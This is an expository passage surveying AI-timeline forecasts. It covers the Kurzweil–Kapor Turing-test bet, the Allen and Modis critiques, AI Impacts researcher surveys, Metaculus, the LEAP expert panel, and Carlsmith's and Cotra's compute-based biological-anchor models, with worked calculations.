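### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

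In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

Turing had left most details of the test open, so the two men had to agree on their own. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges chat by text with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews, against the five minutes that Turing had in mind. All the candidates try to seem human and may invent life stories. The computer then has to pass two tests:

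- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking requirement is strange because a machine that no judge can tell from a person would still fail somewhat less than half of all trials, since its place among the four would be a matter of luck. The rules call for at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer has to pass. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member may have to decide that number.

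The bet also requires a computer to hide some of its abilities. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that a machine which solved any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine, so it would have to appear much less intelligent than it was. Kapor, in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), described the test as communicating by text at least as competently as a person. A system could now meet that description and still fail the test because nobody had trained it to imitate human ignorance. A win for Kapor would therefore not show that AI was still below human level, although a win for Kurzweil would be strong evidence of human-level conversation.

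When some people announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil did not try to claim an easy victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, published a transcript of his own conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus about his bet, 524 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

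### Allen and the complexity of the brain

The best-known attack on Kurzweil's view of software is an October 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, who argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks their argument into steps. People could get the necessary software by understanding the brain scientifically, by copying a brain without fully understanding it, or by writing something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would work in time.

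They based their doubt that science would explain the brain on what they called the complexity brake: "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2015). Each discovery forces scientists to revise what they thought they understood, so progress is irregular rather than exponential, even though the brain is finite and the brake must eventually release. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan does not explain how the scanned parts behave. They also thought that research on writing AI from scratch was far from its goal and not speeding up.

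The complexity brake directly challenges Kurzweil's equations because it suggests that knowledge gets harder to find as it accumulates. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil first complained that Allen had apparently not read his book, had cited only a 2001 essay, and had left the book's arguments unanswered. The book's main argument on this point is that the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, but it has only a few types of neuron, wired in a basic pattern that repeats billions of times. Scientists can therefore understand it by explaining the pattern, without explaining every copy.

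That reply is good for the cerebellum but less convincing for the parts of the brain that do the reasoning. AI Impacts concluded that Allen had not adequately supported the claims about slow progress, and that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with them. It also concluded that settling the matter would require better measures of progress in neuroscience and AI.

So far, Allen and Greaves have been more accurate about the brain than about AI. Nobody has a full scientific account of human thought, and the complexity brake may well be real. But their conclusion depended on all three routes failing, and AI from scratch, which they thought was barely accelerating, is the one that has advanced rapidly.

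### Modis and curves that level off

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accepts that computing has grown exponentially but denies that any such growth lasts. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that growth in nature and society follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens:

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-\alpha (t - t_0)}}$$

Here $M$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the midpoint, and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to the exponential $M e^{\alpha (t - t_0)}$, so one cannot tell from early data which of the two is correct.

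Modis estimated how much growth remains when people begin to notice an explosion. The exponential runs 15% above the S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, leaving about a sevenfold increase to come. Modis then marked the "knee", the moment when growth starts to have a serious effect on society, in real cases. The knee came at about 7% of the ceiling for American oil production, 8% for world population, and about 12.5% for transistors per chip. So at most a fourteenfold increase should follow the knee, which is much too little for a Singularity.

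This limit has failed for the quantity Kurzweil cares about. In 2005 he wrote that information technology was just reaching the knee, and by his figures the computing power that a dollar buys has since grown 11,200-fold, or 800 times as much as Modis's limit allows. The method was weak anyway, because an exponential has no knee. As Modis himself points out, the bend in the graph moves whenever someone changes the vertical scale, and any definition based on social effects is subjective. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil moved the start of the steep part of the curve to the early 2020s.

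Kurzweil replied, in a response printed with Modis's chapter, that he had made the same point about S-curves in the book. He argued that each technology levels off, but the price of computing keeps falling as one technology replaces another. He expected three-dimensional chips to replace flat ones, and calculated that the laws of physics allow a further improvement of trillions of times. Modis answered that the small S-curves lie inside a larger one that also levels off, and wrote in *there will be no singularity extended* (2011) that there are slow periods between one curve and the next. The slower doubling since 2005 could be such a period. But Modis never measured the larger curve for the price of computing, so his argument doesn't give a date when growth should stop.

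Kurzweil also dismissed much of Modis's evidence, including the size of the American economy, because it did not concern information technology. Modis had found that an S-curve fitted American output about three times better than an exponential by a standard statistical measure. Kurzweil dismissed this economic evidence too quickly, because in his own appendix the second exponential comes from the growing resources the economy can put into computing. If economic growth slows, those resources can keep growing at the same rate only by taking an ever larger share of output.

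Modis has also applied S-curves to historical milestones. He wrote in 2012 that if these were accelerating exponentially, 2025 alone should contain more of them than the whole twentieth century. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he counted AI as one new milestone, about as important as the internet, and expected the next around 2050 to 2052. He still thinks that the rise in technological novelty may soon begin to slow (Modis, 2026). These forecasts have the same weakness as Kurzweil's long chart, since they depend on one person's judgement of what counts as a milestone, including whether "AI" covers one invention or a century of them.

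### Kurzweil's record

In 2010 Kurzweil graded his past predictions and found 86% correct. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. A large gap is not surprising, because Kurzweil was grading himself and the score depends on how the grader treats vague wording, near misses and predictions that came true a few years late. Some of his predictions, though, are specific enough to check without much judgement.

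| Prediction | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human at chess | 1990 | 2000 | Correct, in 1997 |
| Flying drones are common in war | 1999 | 2009 | Correct |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | About 2001 | About 2011 | Wrong |
| Drugs let people eat as much as they want without gaining weight | 2005 | 2010 to 2015 | Wrong |
| Technology can return Kurzweil to a biological age of forty | 2009 | 2024 | Wrong |

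Five predictions are too few to establish a success rate, but the correct ones are about computers and machines, while the wrong ones are all about the human body. This pattern matters more for the 2045 forecast than for the 2029 one because Kurzweil's Singularity has come to depend on biology.

In the 2024 book Kurzweil keeps both years and writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", but he changes the quantity that was supposed to determine the 2045 date. In 2005 he defined the Singularity as the point when the computers produced in one year would be a billion times as powerful as all living human brains. He now expects people to extend their own minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, after connecting the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The two multiples measure different things, because the new one compares a person with the same person's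 unaided brain.

Kurzweil is just as confident about ageing. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024, he answered "Absolutely" when asked whether anyone in the audience would live to be five hundred. He also predicted that by 2029 medical progress will give people who look after themselves an extra year of life for every year that passes. In about 2001 he had expected average life expectancy to rise at that rate within ten years.

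## Surveys, forecasting crowds and expert panels, 2012 to 2026

Kurzweil's dates depend on one person's choices. Since 2012 several groups have instead collected forecasts from many people, including AI researchers, users of forecasting websites and members of standing expert panels. Their headline dates run from the early 2030s to the twenty-second century. People disagree that much about AI, but part of the spread comes from how the organisers word the questions and combine the answers.

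### From answers to a date

AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the largest in its series, combined a few thousand answers into a single year. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI, the milestone that covers every task, in two ways. Half of the respondents answered in the fixed-probabilities form, estimating how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half answered in the fixed-years form, estimating the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

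In both forms, each respondent supplies three points on a curve that rises over time from 0% towards 100%. To fill in the rest, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, $k$ for the shape and $\theta$ for the scale:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here $F(t)$ is the chance that the milestone arrives within $t$ years, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. If a respondent gave probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for the times $t_1, t_2, t_3$, the computer picks the $k$ and $\theta$ that make the sum of the squared errors, $\sum_i (p_i - F(t_i))^2$, as small as possible. The last step is to average the curves of all $n$ respondents, year by year:

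$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j(t)$$

The survey's headline date, 2047, is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Few respondents need have named a year near it.

The form of the question makes a big difference. Respondents were randomly assigned to estimate either how many years it would take for HLMI to reach fixed probabilities or how probable it would be within fixed numbers of years. In the fitted curves, the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. The raw answers show a similar gap. The median respondent in the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second gave it 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

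Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally, which makes the headline date a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers.

### How much the averaging matters

In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and tested each of these steps. The gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. He replaced it with flexible curves that match the points exactly, and this hardly changed the overall result. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, but some were terrible. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely.

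The averaging method matters much more. Suppose three people put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35%, which is far from what any of them believes, and the median is 10%. If they say 20%, 98% and 100% for 2100, the mean is 73% and the median is 98%. A curve made from medians starts lower than one made from means and is higher later, because a few people with early dates raise the mean at first and a few doubters lower it later. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he checked.

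Disagreement is most extreme for FAOL, the milestone that covers every occupation. The probabilities respondents gave for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. An average of around 50% for those years therefore reflects a divided group in which hardly anyone thinks the odds are about even.

The table compares the published method with Adamczewski's preferred one, which pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. His rerun of the published method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

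| Questions used | How the curves are combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL) | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The mean probability of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents expect it to take many centuries or never happen. They do not have this effect on the median.

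Adamczewski had only "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, so the 2073 in the last row is not a correction of 2047. He chose the median partly because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years. He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0% or 100%. If one person says 0.1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 1%. But this method does not work on the survey data, because too many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year.

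Adamczewski's firmest advice was to show how much the respondents disagree. In his pooled figures, the middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He would say that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103, rather than give a single year. Few people follow that advice. Of seven academic papers he found that cited either of the survey's dates, six gave only the date for HLMI, and one gave both that and the later date for FAOL.

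The respondents seem not to realise how much their forecasts differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

### The surveys from 2012 to 2024

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first widely cited survey of this kind in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) answered. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that equals or beats a typical person in most professions, a much less demanding definition than the later one with the same name. The median dates for reaching it were 2022 with a 10% chance, 2040 with 50% and 2075 with 90%.

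The mix of respondents affected the median date for a 50% chance. The largest of the four groups, 72 people from conferences on AGI, gave a median of 2040. The 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers gave 2050. As with the older predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it sooner.

AI Impacts avoided this problem by writing to everyone who had recently published at certain leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of its surveys. The questions have stayed almost the same since. The surveys covered two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six publication venues in 2023.

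| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | About 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those months. Surveying researchers from more venues does not explain the jump, since respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest. The difference between the two forms of question also does not explain it, since even the longer of the two waits in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022.

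The raw answers about full automation also moved earlier. In 2016 the median answers were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. In 2023 the median answers to the fixed-probability questions were 40, 70 and 100 years. The seven years between the surveys account for only part of the 30-year drop in the median for a 50% chance.

It is less clear that researchers had learnt enough about HLMI to justify moving its date by thirteen years. The surveys also include 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a song that reaches the charts. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of these moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year. The two results can be consistent, because a small increase in the expected speed of progress changes a distant date more than a near one. Still, mood probably explains part of the thirteen-year shift.

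The 10% dates have moved little compared with the 50% dates. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance was two years later in 2023 than in 2016. Much of the change was therefore in the middle of the distribution, among dates that used to be forty or fifty years away.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents had seen one more year of progress than those surveyed in 2023, but almost none of the progress made in 2025 and 2026.

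### Who answers, and what they know

In 2023 the organisers reached 18,459 working email addresses, but only 15% of those people took part, so the results may be biased. If people who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, the survey's dates will be too early.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has replied to this and other complaints. In *FAQ*, she writes that a response rate of about 10% is normal when more than 20,000 people are invited, and that a more recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents $50 each so that people with no special interest would also answer. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions. Grace and colleagues also looked up non-respondents and report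 that most groups took part at similar rates.

One exception was people with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee and expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for this would make the headline date a little earlier, whereas most critics suspect a correction would make it later.

Grace's best evidence concerns the risk from AI rather than the dates. The median respondent put the risk of human extinction or something similar at 5%, and the median is the same among respondents who had barely thought about the subject. This is a good reply to the charge that worried researchers inflated the risk estimate, but it does not show that the date estimates would also stay the same if only those respondents were counted.

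Another of Grace's figures can put a limit on the damage to the dates. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and Grace takes this as a rough upper bound on the share who work on AI safety. Suppose, as the worst case, that all of these people were certain HLMI would arrive by 2047. Without them, the average chance for that year would fall from 50% to

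$$\frac{50 - 10.3}{100 - 10.3} \approx 44\%.$$

So an excess of AI safety researchers among the respondents cannot explain the result. A milder bias spread over thousands of ordinary researchers could distort it more, and Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. One way to measure it would be to offer some people much more than $50 and compare their answers with those of people offered $50.

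The inconsistent answers are a more serious objection. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moves the date by 69 years, and asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities doubles the wait, so it is hard to believe that respondents have a settled opinion for the survey to measure. Grace lists this first among the survey's weaknesses and calls the experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable". The organisers respond by using every wording each time and publishing the differences. This makes comparisons between years fairly trustworthy, since the same distortions should affect each survey, but it does much less to make the date itself reliable.

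Critics also doubt that AI researchers are the right people to ask. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and they cite research in which subject experts forecast badly. They reply that the average of many poor guesses can still be quite accurate. That is true when the errors are independent and cancel out. But the effects of wording show that respondents share some errors, which averaging 2,778 answers does not remove. Some milestones these researchers placed decades away have already been reached.

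Respondents' time in the field and citation counts had no significant effect on the dates they gave for HLMI.

Grace's last defence of the surveys is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI is betting on some view of the future, and the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but not to treat 2047 as a precise estimate. Grace recommends using the figures only as a rough guide.

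### Metaculus and its four tests

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, the site that hosts the question about Kurzweil's bet. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, and the site records their accuracy. Each question needs a test that outsiders can check, so that someone can eventually decide who was right. In 2020 the site opened two questions about AGI, each with four tests that a single system has to pass.

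| | "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on sentences that require common sense to interpret | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
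| Learning or physical skill | Explore the whole of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from its instructions, using a robot body |

The tests are clearer than a definition such as "matches people at most cognitive work", but they measure something else. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a small business. An AI that could replace every office worker would fail the full question if robots were too clumsy to build the model car, so the date for the full question is partly a forecast about robotics.

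Some of the detailed rules in the weak question are out of date. One requires that the system saw fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which was sensible when researchers trained AI on chosen datasets. Companies now train models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten, so a model that could easily pass the exam could still fail to qualify. Somebody also has to take the trouble to run the video game test. Forecasters therefore have to guess how strictly the site will apply such rules as well as how good AI will become.

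The medians have moved much further than the researcher surveys' medians. In 2020 the median for the full question was about fifty years away. By December 2024 it was 2031, and it stayed in the early 2030s through 2025. The median for the weak question fell by more than a decade in the first half of 2022, when Google and its sister company DeepMind presented several models that could handle a much wider range of tasks than earlier ones.

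A crowd that can update daily will react faster than researchers who answer a questionnaire every year or two. But good forecasters should not move predictably in one direction, because if they expect to lower their estimate next year, they should lower it now. The forecast date moved about forty years earlier within five years, which suggests that the 2020 forecast was poor or that the news since then was very surprising. The shift is weak evidence that the newer date is right. The users are also self-selected, like the people at Müller and Bostrom's AGI conferences, and they get little reward for accuracy on a question that may not resolve for decades.

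### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel combines AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute also surveys members of the public. Because it puts new questions to the same people over time, it can see whether individuals have changed their minds, which AI Impacts cannot do because it surveys a fresh sample each time.

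Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
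- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same article describes the first condition differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The 90th percentile is a lower standard than the top, so a reader who sees only the footnote will think the experts were forecasting something harder.

The definition is less demanding than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The median expert still gave a later date, 2050, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. The institute first asked for the chance that the event would happen before 2100, and then for the year if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming the event does happen by then, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

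The headline "AGI by 2050" therefore overstates how likely the experts think it is. The overall chance by each date is the stated chance multiplied by 80%.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' overall probability by 2050 is about 40%. An overall probability of 50% corresponds to $0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5\%$ on the conditional scale, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability reaches 40% three years earlier than the experts'.

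This calculation is rough, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median date. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ann gives a 95% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2035. Bob gives 80% and 2070, and Cat gives 50% and 2050. The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, which imply a 40% chance by 2050, half of 80%. But if the experts' own estimates for 2050 are 85% for Ann, 20% for Bob and 25% for Cat, the median is 25%. Calculating the error for the real panel would require the individual answers.

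The panellists had to forecast when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as when it arrives. A vote by informed people is a reasonable way for the institute to settle the question. But experts may take years to agree that a system outperforms good professionals in every office job, and a few occupations where nobody has tested it properly could delay agreement. Anyone who expects such a delay should give a later year than they would for AGI itself. The panel could also agree too early, if an impressive system persuades them before anyone has checked the 90% condition.

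An earlier LEAP result shows how easily a forecast of opinions can be mistaken for a forecast of events. The first version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. They had in fact estimated the share of panellists who would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality, and the institute restated the result that way after readers complained. The two forecasts can be very different, since an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is also sure that most of the panel will not. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability of how a vote will turn out.

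The panel's other answers make 2050 look less cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. The panel expects AI to do a full day's programming soon, but to take about twenty more years to beat strong professionals at every kind of desk work.

The experts also thought AI was more likely to transform society by 2040 than to reach AGI by about then. The institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the writer Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. On average, they gave a 24% chance to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. The total chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040 was therefore 35%, against about 20% for an agreed AGI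 by 2039. Either many experts think AI can change the world that much without passing the AGI test, or they did not compare their two answers.

Few of the panellists had changed their minds dramatically. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the question about importance nine months earlier, the experts' average answer rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

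## Models built on computing power and base rates, 2020 to 2024

Survey respondents give a date without saying how they arrived at it. Between 2020 and 2024, a few researchers tried to derive the date from explicit assumptions that other people could inspect and replace. Most of them worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Muehlhauser had traced the early forecasts, or at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Nearly all of their models compare the computation needed to train a sufficiently capable AI with the amount somebody could afford in a given year. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

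Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when computers would be fast enough to run something like a human mind. Training a modern AI system takes far more computation than running it, because developers train it by running it on enormous numbers of examples and adjusting it as they go. The forecasting models in this section measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers.

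### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published in September 2020, supplied a starting point. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to one that counts the signals passing between neurons. The brain has about $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, matching the brain takes between

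$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17} \text{ FLOP per second.}$$

Of the other methods, one scales up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Another derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and a third looks at how much information moves within the brain. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. Moravec's estimate of $10^{14}$ and Kurzweil's of $10^{16}$ are both within his main range.

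Carlsmith warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. He also pointed out that the Fugaku supercomputer, at about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second, already exceeded the figures he found most plausible. If computing power were the only obstacle, human-level AI could have existed in 2020.

### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used this estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to work out the cost of training. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this more precisely as economic growth ten times as fast as before, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. This definition is based on AI's effects rather than its abilities, although she pictured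 a system that could do most remote work, especially scientific research.

Cotra assumed that such a system would need about ten times the brain's computation, or $10^{16}$ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time a person would need to take in the same amount of data. She then guessed how much experience the system would need, using several possible answers from biology that she called anchors.

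The *lifetime anchor* assumes that an AI learns about as efficiently as a child. A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for $10^9$ seconds, about 32 years, performs $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people do. For example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and was still useless for most jobs.

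The *evolution anchor* assumes that developers must repeat all the computation in animal nervous systems since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a tiny worm, that $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time, and that each performed $10^4$ FLOP per second. Over $10^{16}$ seconds, this comes to $10^{41}$ FLOP.

Three *neural network anchors* use the way that the data requirements of existing AI systems grow with their size. The formula is

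$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha},$$

where $F$ is the computation per subjective second and $P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Cotra's central values were $F = 10^{16}$ and $P = 3 \times 10^{14}$, with $K = 1{,}700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$ from experiments on smaller systems. $H$ is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, $H$ is about a second. For learning to run a research project it could be months.

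With a horizon of nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, these values give roughly $2 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP. Cotra's published median for this anchor is $3 \times 10^{34}$, because she used a range for each input instead of a single number. The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, so she split it into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand.

The *genome anchor* uses the same formula with a horizon of years, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a compact system soon. She estimated that training a network to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost about $200 million in 2020, but only $2 million or $3 million if the genome anchor were right. Companies could easily have afforded the lower amount, but nobody had built such a system.

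| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (weeks to decades) | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
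| More than any of these | No figure | 10% |

The lifetime figure includes a correction for existing AI systems, which had not transformed the economy. DeepMind had used about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Cotra therefore ruled out training requirements below that amount and reduced the probability of requirements up to $10^{27}$ FLOP, arguing that some company would already have paid for such a valuable system. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others.

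The weights are judgements, as Cotra acknowledged. The figures span thirteen powers of ten, so biology by itself rules out very little.

### From computation to a year

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onwards. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the report, lists them:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output.
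- The price of computation halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

For 2025, she started from a $1 billion training run at $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, which buys $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If algorithms become twice as efficient every two and a half years, they are four times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020, so the run is equivalent to $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP with 2020 methods.

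The medium-horizon anchor requires about 19 million times as much, which is 24 doublings. Rising spending contributes 0.5 doublings a year, and falling prices and better algorithms contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3. In about 2042, after 22.5 doublings, spending reaches its limit of roughly $400 billion and growth slows to 0.84 doublings a year. The remaining doublings take two more years, so the anchor is within reach in about 2044.

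The same arithmetic gives the dates below for the other anchors. It leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, which would delay the later dates.

| Anchor | Year it becomes affordable | Running total of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 25% |
| Genome | 2041 | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 65% |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 80% |
| Evolution | 2070 | 90% |

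This is a crude version of the forecast, in which the probability jumps whenever an anchor comes within reach. In the real model each anchor is a wide distribution around its median, so the probability rises smoothly:

$$P(Y) = \sum_i w_i \, \Pr\big(C_i \le A(Y)\big)$$

Here $A(Y)$ is the computation affordable in year $Y$, $C_i$ is the amount required if anchor $i$ is right, and $w_i$ is that anchor's weight. The probability for a single year is $P(Y) - P(Y-1)$. Only about half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% weight counts toward $P(2044)$, which is one reason the full model's median is later than the table suggests.

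The full model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The probability rose by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by about 0.6 points a year from then to 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it underestimated the chance later in the century, because researchers might find routes that do not depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

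### How much the weights matter

Transformative AI would be expected in about 2035 if the short-horizon anchor is right, and in about 2058 if the long-horizon anchor is right. The anchors' computation estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but their dates differ by only 23 years, for the same reason that earlier disagreements about the brain's computing power changed the forecast dates so little.

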